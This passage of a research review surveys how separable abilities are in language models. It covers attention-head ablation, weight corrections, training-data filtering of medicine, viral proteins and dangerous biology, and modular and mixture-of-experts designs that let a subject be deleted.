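| Rhyming | 17 to 33 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, silencing one head lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5% to 50.4% and left the general average unchanged. Earlier work found that this head tends to attend to the second number in a sum, and that another of the five tends to attend to the first. The "mathematics heads" may therefore do something narrow that most calculations require.

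A few heads had much wider effects. When one head in the second layer of the same model was silenced, scores fell by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on the general benchmarks, although the model could still rhyme and swear. The damaged model often repeated a sentence from its own working, and it answered every problem in one programming benchmark with the same function for testing prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call heads with such wide effects universal heads, and found three among this model's 1,024. They excluded universal heads from the lists of specialised heads, so the small losses in the table show only what happens when the universal heads are left on.

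Mathematics depends on general ability much more than the reverse. The model keeps its general ability without the mathematics heads, but it needs far more than those heads to do mathematics. When the researchers kept the heads for a task but switched off most of the others, the model did badly on that task. Similarly, some brain injuries affect one ability and others affect many.

Bair and colleagues give no figures for how silencing the mathematics heads affects code. In the five models for which they list heads, no head ranks in the top five for both abilities, so whatever mathematics and code share may lie mainly in the feed-forward neurons. But the search was noisy, and with 100 tests it found only about a third of the five heads that ranked highest for mathematics when heads were tested one by one.

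Academic knowledge was harder to trace to particular heads. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, silencing the five heads chosen for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity lowered the score in that subject by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. In each of the two smaller Llamas, silencing a single head lowered scores in all three subjects, and on the broad academic test MMLU, to about the level of guessing. Other abilities, including mathematics and reading, hardly changed. That head seems to have helped the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions in general. Armstrong's models were similar in size, and he tested subjects with questions from MMLU and similar exams, so some of the damage he found across subjects could have the same cause.

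Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly, because they lose more points. But a model that starts with 33% in mathematics can't lose 40 points. As a share of the original score, the loss falls from 69% in the smallest Llama to 62% and 52% in the larger ones, and the three Qwen models show no steady trend. The comparison is also complicated because five heads are a larger fraction of a small model.

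### Removing 24 abilities one at a time

An ability may be spread over parts that also do other things, in which case switching off whole neurons or heads is too crude. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, trained a small correction to the model's weights instead. For a weight matrix *W*, the corrected matrix is

*W* + *c* × *BA*

where *c* is a fixed scaling factor, and *B* and *A* are narrow matrices that together can change *W* in only two independent directions. Training adjusts *B* and *A* to close the gap between the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. A penalty discourages corrections that affect ordinary text.

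They did this 24 times to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, targeting a different ability each time. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Before any change, the general score, which covers all 24 abilities, was 0.497. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, was then 11.12.

| Ability targeted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | General score after | Perplexity after |
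|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% | 0% | 0.516 | 11.11 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 0.480 | 11.21 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% | 51.5% | 0.460 | 11.29 |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 0.379 | 12.42 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% | 24.1% | 0.426 | 17.18 |
| Language generation | 100% | 77.8% | 0.415 | 50.60 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 0.519 | 11.04 |
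| Mean of all 24 | 67.5% | 41.6% | 0.472 | 13.90 |

Switching off mathematics or moral reasoning sharply reduced that ability with little effect on the rest. Switching off common sense, reading or language generation had larger side effects, presumably because most of the other tasks depend on them. The method failed on spatial reasoning. Each test had only 20 to 40 questions, so the 2.5-point rise could come from a single answer.

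How far the damage spreads depends heavily on the method. In one task, the model had to identify who received an object in a sentence about two people. When the researchers added noise to the components that a standard method identified as important, accuracy fell by 38 points and the general score fell from 0.50 to 0.04. SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points but left the general score at 0.49. The standard method's result alone would have suggested that this ability could not be separated from the model's other abilities.

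Scores near zero, such as a zero in mathematics, don't show that the model has lost the ability being tested. A model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones should score about 50%, and one that reliably prefers the wrong answer must still be able to tell them apart. The method's training objective, as Fu and colleagues write it, keeps rewarding the model after the right and wrong answers become equally probable, and in some of their examples the model did end up favouring the wrong answer. Exact ties could also produce low scores if they counted as failures.

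### Why ablation can mislead

A network with silenced neurons runs in a state that never occurred in training. Zero may be far from a neuron's normal value, and the unusual input may make later layers malfunction even if they didn't need the neuron's information. Researchers can instead substitute the neuron's average activity or its activity on another text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats these methods as different doses of the same intervention. A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it.

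Suppose that a neuron's activity is 4 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. Setting it to 3, the midpoint, removes the signal, and setting it to 2 on a true statement reverses it. Setting it to zero puts it 3 below the midpoint, three times as far as a false statement would. An experimenter who meant to delete the signal would instead have added a strong signal that the statement is false. In practice, the difference between using zero and using the average can be small. When Bair and colleagues replaced the mathematics heads' output with its average, the GSM8K score fell by 36 points, compared with 41 when they set it to zero.

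Other parts of the network may also compensate for the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another could partly replace its function. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the result. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but imperfect and noisy compensation for individual attention heads in several models.

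Compensation makes a part look less important than it is. If medicine and law both use a neuron, and another neuron takes over when a researcher silences it, the damage table won't show that both abilities used the first neuron. This is less of a problem for judging whether a loss spreads, since both abilities survived. But a larger cut that also removed the backup neuron could harm both, so a small cut with no side effects doesn't guarantee that a larger one will have none.

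Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove knowledge or an ability. Developers usually judge it by whether the model fails on the target domain and still does well elsewhere. SCALPEL's result for mathematics would pass this test, but the training may only have suppressed the ability. If so, the good scores elsewhere don't show that the model's other abilities can work without mathematics.

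## Leaving a subject out of training

Damaging a trained model can hide an ability instead of removing it, or break parts that other abilities share. Leaving a subject out of the training data avoids both problems because the model never learns it. If the model's other abilities match those of a model trained on everything, they did not need that subject. Data filtering is therefore the cleanest test of dependence, but it is expensive because every comparison requires training a new model from scratch.

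Leaving medicine or dangerous biology out of a model's training has so far done little harm to its abilities in distant subjects and some harm to its abilities in ordinary biology. Leaving out computer code seems to have wider effects.

### Two ways to remove medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with and without the medical content. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because models of this size are too weak to show dangerous abilities. They chose biology as the subject to keep that was nearest to medicine, since performance in biology should be among the first to drop if other subjects depend on medicine.

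Leaving medicine out of training required defining it. The definition covered symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology, but not psychology, public health, childcare or non-medical biochemistry. It therefore included some of what schools teach as biology.

In document filtering, a classifier (a small model trained to recognise medical content) labels each document, and the researchers discard those it labels medical. This also removes a lot of non-medical text, because only about half the tokens in the discarded documents were medical. It still misses a lot of medical text, because 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens but the classifier flagged only 18%.

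Token filtering labels each token separately. If a page about farming mentions food poisoning, the filter can take out the words about the illness and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

To compare the two methods, they trained models with 521 million parameters, using filters of varying strictness that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both methods reduced the models' ability in medicine equally, token filtering reduced their ability in biology less than document filtering did. So at least part of the harm document filtering did to biology came from removing useful text along with the medicine, rather than from biology depending on medicine.

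### The compute slowdown

A rise in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted it into computing power. The loss of ordinary, unfiltered models falls predictably as training compute *C* grows:

*L* = *k* × *C*^(−α)

where *k* and α are constants that the researchers estimate from the unfiltered models. They then take a filtered model trained with compute *C*(filtered), measure its loss on medical papers, and find the compute *C*(unfiltered) at which an ordinary model would have the same loss. The slowdown is

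*C*(filtered) / *C*(unfiltered)

The largest models trained with token removal predicted medical papers only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, an ordinary model needed about one-thirtieth of the compute to match the filtered model.

Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in parameters. On medical papers, the token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good as an ordinary model with 22 million, while the document-filtered model was about as good as one with 330 million.

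The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the 30. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, and the largest used only about 900 times as much compute, so a 7,000-fold slowdown appears to depend on extending the curve below the smallest model. Large slowdowns can also come from moderate differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If α were 0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss 19% higher.

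With both methods, the slowdown increased with model size. Larger models learn more medicine from unfiltered text, so removing the medical text has a larger effect on them.

### What the filtered models could still do

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to answer questions and gave them two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American. The filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. They also did badly at writing their own answers. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of poisoning by bacterial toxins, one model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the token-filtered models' answers 10 to 20 times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's.

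Filtering had no noticeable effect on answers to questions outside biology and medicine on MMLU, a broad academic test. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. The filtered models followed everyday instructions about as well as unfiltered ones.

Stricter filters lowered performance on everything, including subjects far from medicine. They removed up to half of the training text, which would probably make a model worse at most things whatever the text was about. The decline might also mean that every subject depends on some medical knowledge. Comparing the filtered model with one trained without the same amount of randomly chosen text would separate the two explanations, just as silencing random neurons does in ablation experiments.

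Rathi and Radford tested how fast the missing ability would return by retraining the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as one that had learned medicine and then gone through a standard unlearning method. This supports the view that filtering prevents an ability from forming, while unlearning mostly hides it.

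The filtered models still learned something about medicine. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so some medical text got through. The models could distinguish medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model could, but they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so they had apparently learned to recognise medicine as a topic without learning much of its content.

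### A larger model without dangerous biology

In the largest of these experiments, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left out a narrower subject, training models with 6.9 billion parameters without text related to biological weapons. They used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter of their two filters then discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text.

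Such a crude filter must have discarded many harmless documents. But the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, repeating a little of the remaining text to do so, so any difference between them can't be due to less training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent net loss on tests outside biology. These tests covered 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, physical common sense, story passages and everyday situations. This is good evidence that general ability in models of this size does not depend on the text removed from training.

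The researchers also gave the models 1,000 questions together with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well. Removing the subject from training had taken away their knowledge of dangerous biology, but they were still largely able to read a technical passage about it and use what it said.

### Spillover into biology

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. To detect harm to performance in biology more sensitively, they measured how much probability a model gave to the text of the right answer, rather than counting right answers. They also tested suppression during training. After filtering out medical documents, they interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents.

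The table gives the rise in loss on exam answers compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size | Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document filtering | 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 113 million | Token filtering | 2.39 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 113 million | Filtering and suppression | 3.94 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| 1.03 billion | Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
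| 1.03 billion | Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| 1.03 billion | Filtering and suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

With document filtering, the larger model typically gave each token of the right answer 28% of its usual probability in medicine, 64% in biology and 97% in other subjects. Loss rose about a third as much in biology as in medicine. Across the four model sizes Glarou and Jaggi tested, this ratio ranged from 24% to 35%, with no sign that larger models avoided the spillover.

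The models may have done worse at biology simply because they had read less of it, so this result doesn't establish that biology depends on medicine. The filter removed a fifth of all tokens to catch 99% of the medical documents, and fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. Many of the others were probably about biology. The definition of medicine also included human physiology, which biology exams cover.

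Another of Glarou and Jaggi's results supports the same conclusion. In their smallest model, document filtering raised the loss on biology papers 1.29 times as much as it raised the loss on medical papers. The filter had probably removed a lot of biology too, since removing only medicine would be expected to harm medicine more than biology.

Suppression did more damage to medicine, but a smaller share of that damage spread to other subjects. In the largest model, the loss on biology rose 14% as much as the loss on medicine. The spread depended heavily on whether ordinary training and suppression shared the training algorithm's running record of past adjustments, which it uses to calculate the next one. In a small model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 with a shared record and by 0.57 with separate records, although the loss on general text was almost the same in both cases. As with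 ablation, the measured spillover depends on the method as well as the subjects.

The document-filtered models also predicted the remaining kinds of text slightly better than unfiltered models did, with a loss 0.02 to 0.03 lower. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models had trained on other text in place of medicine. This fits the idea that subjects compete for a model's capacity, but the improvement may have come from the additional text rather than from any capacity that medicine would have used.

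Glarou and Jaggi's experiments also show that the compute slowdown, which uses loss on medical papers, doesn't measure only missing medical knowledge. Their document-filtered model with 521 million parameters needed only about 120,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Yet its loss on medical exam answers went from 1.37 above the unfiltered model's to 1.54 above. Part of the original gap on medical papers must therefore have come from unfamiliarity with how they are written.

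### Protein models without viruses

A similar experiment used protein language models, which are trained on proteins instead of human language. Each protein is written as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and the models learn to fill in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters without the proteins of viruses. In the strictest version, they also left out similar proteins from other organisms.

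The loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. At 650 million parameters, the loss on viral proteins rose by 0.36 to 0.44.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations, by correlating the predictions with laboratory measurements. This shows how the correlation improved between the smallest model and the largest:

| Proteins tested | Trained on all proteins | Trained without viruses |
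|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The dependence runs mostly in one direction. The models did not need viral proteins to learn about other proteins, but training on other proteins gave them about a third of the usual improvement on viral ones. In the two largest models, leaving out viral proteins harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it functions. This may be because the same physical rules govern the stability of all proteins, while function depends more on what a virus does.

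Training on viruses also seemed to interfere slightly with what the models learned about other proteins. The two largest models were 0.60 and 0.73 percentage points better at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other if they had trained without viruses. When the researchers later fine-tuned a filtered model on viruses until it caught up, its loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, which was more harm than leaving viruses out had done.

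### Leaving out a skill

Medicine and virology consist largely of facts that other subjects rarely use. Code and mathematics contain facts too, but they also give a model practice in following exact steps and tracking intermediate results, which many other tasks require.

Researchers have tested this mostly by changing the amount of code in pretraining. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which removing code harmed question answering in several domains. Removing the code also reduced the amount of training text, which could explain some of the harm. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) kept the amount of text constant when they studied how code affects reasoning and ordinary language tasks.

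Holding the total constant creates another difficulty, because every token of code replaces a token of ordinary text. Suppose one model trains on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and another on 80 billion tokens of ordinary text and 20 billion of code. The second model's training data includes code but also has a fifth less ordinary text. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* therefore uses two designs, one with a fixed total and another that adds code to a fixed amount of ordinary text.

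*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compares many existing models and finds that they reason best in ordinary language when code makes up 15% to 25% of their training data. Aryabumi and colleagues had put the best share at 25%. Both results suggest that a model trained without code would reason somewhat worse about problems that don't involve code. However, the existing models differ in many other ways, and the 460-million-parameter models that *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* uses as a check were only a tenth of the way through training.

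An experiment in *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) comes closer to a damage table. The researchers trained models with fewer than a billion parameters, leaving out one source of data at a time, and measured the change in loss on code, mathematics and general knowledge. A collection of code helped mathematics more than a collection of mathematical web pages helped code. This agrees with the finding that silencing a model's code neurons lowers its mathematics scores, and adds a comparison with the effect of mathematics on code. Wikipedia contributed little to code or mathematics.

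Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a broad collection of educational web pages, caused the most widespread harm. *MobileLLM-R1* suggests that this is because the pages connect many domains. They also contain text about all of those domains, so leaving them out directly removes some of the training text on each one.

Training can even give a model practice in a skill without teaching it any facts. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick and Saratchandran (2026) first trained small language models on abstract data generated by algorithms. Using this data for as little as 1% of the training tokens was enough to improve performance on questions that require a chain of facts, such as where the director of a film was born. Scores on one benchmark rose by up to 3.9 points.

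The gain did not extend consistently to questions that require comparing or combining independent facts. Timing also mattered, since mixing the abstract data into ordinary text worked much less well, and using it after pretraining gave no benefit. So a skill can transfer to text that shares no subject with the training data, but only to tasks that use the skill.

### Closeness or breadth

Leaving out a subject may do more harm to closely related subjects, which would explain these results. Leaving out medicine harmed biology much more than it harmed other subjects. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) finds that training on one domain sometimes helps another and sometimes harms it, and suggests that the effect depends on how similar their texts are, measured by the short sequences of words they share.

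Similarity between texts can't fully explain these effects, though. Code looks little like ordinary prose, and the abstract data contained no natural language, yet both affected how well models reasoned in words. The number of tasks that use an ability also seems to matter.

The effect of leaving out a subject may also depend on whether other training data teaches the same things. A model trained without medicine doesn't learn the names of drugs, but few other tasks need them. It also loses some practice in reasoning from symptoms to causes. Many tasks need that skill, but text about car repairs or failed harvests can provide similar practice. Code may be harder to replace because ordinary prose rarely contains long, exact procedures. If this is right, a subject is safe to leave out when other tasks rarely need what it teaches, or when other text teaches it too.

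That would explain why filtering out medicine does so little harm, but the comparison with code is loose because the experiments used different models, data and tests. A stronger test would remove equal amounts of medicine and code from the same training data and give every model the same questions.

### Losses that the tests could miss

Multiple-choice tests detect small losses poorly. MMLU has 454 questions on high-school and college biology. If two models each get about half of them right, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so a real loss of five points could easily be mistaken for chance. A small model that scores little better than guessing also has few points to lose. This may be why Rathi and Radford saw only a slight drop in biology, while Glarou and Jaggi found a clear one by measuring probabilities.

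Models can also answer such questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test of dangerous biology, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

Measuring how well a model predicts text avoids some of these problems but can miss changes in reasoning. Shinnick and Saratchandran's abstract data improved multi-step reasoning but left text prediction about the same. A filter could presumably weaken a model's reasoning without visibly raising its loss.

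The results may not extend to other subjects or to much larger models. Medical text is relatively easy for a classifier to find because it has a large specialised vocabulary. Law and history overlap with news and fiction, so a filter would miss more of them or remove more text on other subjects. Even the largest model in these experiments, with 6.9 billion parameters, is small by current standards. A more capable model might learn more from the text that a filter misses, but it might also make more use of connections between distant subjects. A lawyer handling a medical negligence claim needs to understand the treatment, and a programmer writing hospital software needs to know how doctors use it. A model without medicine would be most likely to fail on problems like these, but tests that keep each subject separate contain few of them.

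## Training a model so that a subject can be removed

In ordinary training, a page on any subject can change any parameter in a model. Abilities may end up hard to separate because they depend on one another, or only because nothing in training kept them apart. In the simulations of evolution, networks became modular when something, such as a penalty on connections, put mixed networks at a disadvantage. Researchers have since trained language models to store knowledge of a subject in one part of the network, which they can later delete. If the other abilities survive the deletion, much of the entanglement comes from how developers train models.

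### Reserving part of the network

Before each adjustment to the parameters, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each one would affect the loss. The resulting list of numbers, called the gradient, determines how much each parameter changes. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, researchers block part of the gradient, depending on what the text is about. Suppose a network has two parameters and a page about frogs gives the gradient (0.4, 0.3). Ordinary training adjusts both parameters. To reserve the first for biology, researchers change the gradient to (0.4, 0), so that training on the page adjusts only the first parameter.

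*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Selective Gradient Masking. It reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the target subject and treats three kinds of text differently.

| Text | Parts of the model in use | Parts the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved parts only |
| A sample of text on other subjects | All except the reserved parts | All except the reserved parts |
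| Everything else | All | All |

The sample in the second row trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved parts. If history and biology both need some piece of knowledge, the rest of the model has to learn its own copy. After training, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero, which removes any knowledge that only those parts contained.

The third row allows for labelling mistakes. An article about medicine may explain how cells divide, for example, but have no biology label. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They set out to remove Spanish but left a fifth of it, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled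 Spanish had mostly changed the reserved parts, so once a subject starts to collect in one place, more of it tends to collect there. However, languages separate easily in ordinary models too, so biology is a harder test.

### A Wikipedia model without biology

For that test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons. They also trained two filtered models for the same number of steps, one without biology articles and one without those or articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

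Like Rathi and Radford, they convert each loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it, but they report the result as a penalty:

penalty = 1 − *C*(match) / *C*(full)

Here *C*(match) is that compute, and *C*(full) is the compute used to train an ordinary model of the same size. A penalty of 50% means that an ordinary model could have matched the altered one with half the compute, and a negative penalty means that the altered model did better than the ordinary one.

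| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | Culture, geography, history and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Selective Gradient Masking removed about 99% of what the model would have learned about biology and 5% of what it would have learned about general text (the paper also gives this second figure as 6%). The 99% is approximate because the smallest ordinary model in the comparison used about 2% of the full compute, so the researchers had to extend their curve to reach 1%. Even so, biology separated from general text far more cleanly than academic subjects did when Armstrong and colleagues silenced neurons in ordinary models.

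The model trained with biology articles filtered out had a 7% penalty on the neighbouring subjects, even though its training data included slightly more about them than the ordinary model's did. So biology articles help a model with medicine and chemistry. Some of that help may be direct, because each article had only one label, and an article about the heart could be labelled biology and still teach medicine.

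The same filter lowered the model's loss on general text as much as 10% more compute would have, although it freed only 3.7% of the training tokens for other subjects. Biology may have been taking up capacity that the model could otherwise have used for general knowledge. But this is weak evidence, because converting losses into compute magnifies small differences.

With Selective Gradient Masking, the penalty on neighbouring subjects was 38%, over five times as high as with the biology filter. The Spanish experiment suggests why. Most medical articles were in the "everything else" group, so whatever in them resembled biology could collect in the reserved parts, which the researchers then deleted. If so, much of the 38% comes from deleting too much, rather than from medicine depending on biology.

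A more serious problem with using this model to study entanglement is that it never became good at biology. Even before the researchers deleted anything, its penalty on biology was 85%, because biology articles could change only a tiny part of the network. The model therefore can't show whether a strong ability in biology is separable.

A more informative version of the model had 256 reserved neurons per layer, and biology text could also change some shared parameters, including those that represent individual tokens. Before removal, its penalty was 30% on biology and 3% on the neighbouring subjects, and it was slightly better than the ordinary model on general text. Removal raised the biology penalty to 88%. So a model can learn biology reasonably well and then lose most of it, but the better it learns the subject, the more of it seems to remain in the shared parts.

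Retraining results support the view that the knowledge was absent from the model after removal, not just suppressed. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, as did the model with the stricter filter. A model that had learned biology and then been treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

### Separating details from shared knowledge

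*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) divides a model by the source of its knowledge instead of by subject. Each feed-forward layer of the 1-billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each of about six million Wikipedia articles is assigned 100 random neurons from the pool, and these are on when the model trains on that article. Each pool neuron is therefore used for about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only about one pool neuron.

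The researchers don't label any fact as shared or specific. If only one article mentions a fact, the shared neurons receive one update that teaches it and many unrelated updates that interfere with it. The article's own neurons receive less interference, so they learn the fact first and leave little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that many articles repeat accumulate in the shared neurons.

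To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off its neurons and used those of the most similar article instead. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article, except those that a model trained without the article could also predict. It kept facts that also appeared in other articles. Two standard unlearning methods weakened both kinds of fact at about the same rate. Knowledge that seems entangled when researchers try to remove it after training can therefore be separable if they prepare for its removal during training.

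This design did not measurably lower scores on four general benchmarks. The model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for a standard transformer (the usual design for language models) with the same number of parameters. But these tests could easily miss a loss of ability. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, the two models scored 53% and 51%, so neither had much ability to lose.

Removing an article is also much easier than removing a subject. Because each article's set of neurons is random, the neurons of 100 articles cover about 72% of the pool. Permanently deleting the neurons of every medical article would destroy nearly all of the pool, but the medical facts that several articles repeat would survive in the shared neurons.

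Developers could instead treat a whole subject as one source, if they decide to before training. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the seven Harry Potter books, training another model on the books and 5,000 groups of web pages. With the books' neurons turned off, the model predicted their text about as well as one that had not been trained on them. But few other texts depend on knowing the Harry Potter stories, so this is weak evidence that a subject like medicine could be removed the same way.

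### Do "experts" divide work by subject?

Some language models consist partly of separate sub-networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer contains many small networks called experts. A router, learned during training, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 of these experts in each layer and routes each token to eight of them. Because only a few experts process each token, developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. If one expert handled medicine and another law, developers could remove medicine by deleting the expert that handled it.

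The name "expert" is misleading, though. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) studied two models, OLMoE-1B-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, it identified the 20 features of the model's activity that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, then sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 topics. If an expert handled a single topic, all 20 features would belong to it, while random sorting would spread them over about 16.6 topics. In the deepest layer tested in each model, the average was 10.8 topics per expert for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss. A broad subject such as medicine could cover several of the 50 topics, but the experts still seem to handle many unrelated things.

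The way developers train routers may partly explain this. Routers tend to overuse a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, so developers usually penalise uneven use. If a batch of training text is mostly medical, the penalty encourages the router to spread medical tokens over all the experts. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that unrelated topics interfere less when they share an expert, because they rarely occur together.

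Experts do specialise by domain to some degree. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* looked for neurons that were important to only one of several domains, such as medicine, mathematics or code. In the six models it studied, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of a given domain's exclusive neurons. The router also sent those experts 4 to 26 percentage points more of the domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens. But exclusive neurons made up only 28% to 40% of the neurons most important to a domain, so deleting the "medical" experts would harm other abilities and leave some medical ability intact.

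The answer also depends on how researchers define specialisation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures both which tokens the router sends to an expert and which words the expert makes more likely. The paper describes the definition of a domain for a language model as an open question.

Developers can also assign experts to particular data from the start. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model that organisations can contribute to without sharing their data. Each organisation trains an expert on its own data, and the developers combine these experts with a general one trained on public data, without training them together. An organisation can later withdraw its expert, and the model doesn't need retraining. In tests on 31 tasks, with models of up to 37 billion parameters, adding the independent experts gave an average relative improvement of 41%. This shows that abilities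 learned separately can work together, but an average gain doesn't show how withdrawing one expert would affect each of the other abilities, which a damage table would measure.

### What separability costs

Separate modules work much better with a large shared core. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested this on children's stories, with a small removable module for each of four topics and a core for the other 44. On the core topics, the model's loss matched that of an ordinary model 94% of the way through its training. On a topic whose module was on, it matched an ordinary model at 95%. An older design, which gave each domain an equal-sized module and had no shared core, reached only 25% and 18%. The researchers say that each of its modules had to learn basic language separately, from limited data.

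In the design with a core, a topic still reached 77% with its module off, so removing the module weakened the ability but did not eliminate it. Other stories evidently teach most of what a model needs for a story about aliens.

Roland and colleagues then used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a subject's module had much the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data. Filtering removed more ability from larger models, while performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. However, they trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and one result at 5 billion was anomalous. Average loss on general text could also hide harm to a small neighbouring subject, such as ordinary biology. The researchers accept that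 heavily overlapping abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method.

The efficiency penalty depends on the method as well as the subject. Selective Gradient Masking had a 5% to 6% penalty on general text, but the original form of gradient routing was much less efficient. On the Wikipedia task, a model trained with gradient routing finished with losses similar to those that a model trained without biology articles had reached 20% of the way through its training.

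The largest test of removing a subject used three mixture-of-experts models, including one with 26 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, started with models that had already gone through ordinary training. They copied the eight experts in each layer that text on dangerous biology used most, relative to general text. In further training, that text could change only the copies, and general text only the original experts. They then deleted the copies and applied a standard unlearning method to what was left. For Qwen3.5, the scores were:

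| Stage | Dangerous biology (guessing gives 25%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| After deleting the biology experts | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| After deletion and unlearning | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| After further ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |

Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the model's above-chance score. Unlearning appeared to remove most of the rest, but fine-tuning on data that left out the life sciences brought the score back almost exactly to its level before unlearning, so much of the knowledge had probably remained in the shared parts. Fine-tuning with the biology experts in place and deleting them afterwards worked better, with a final score of 42.8%.

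As in the Wikipedia model, the damage was mainly to neighbouring subjects. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in the overall score. In one of the models, Intern-S2, the score on these ten subjects was 85.8% after unlearning alone and 68.2% after deletion followed by unlearning. On all other subjects, the scores were 84.2% and 83.2%.

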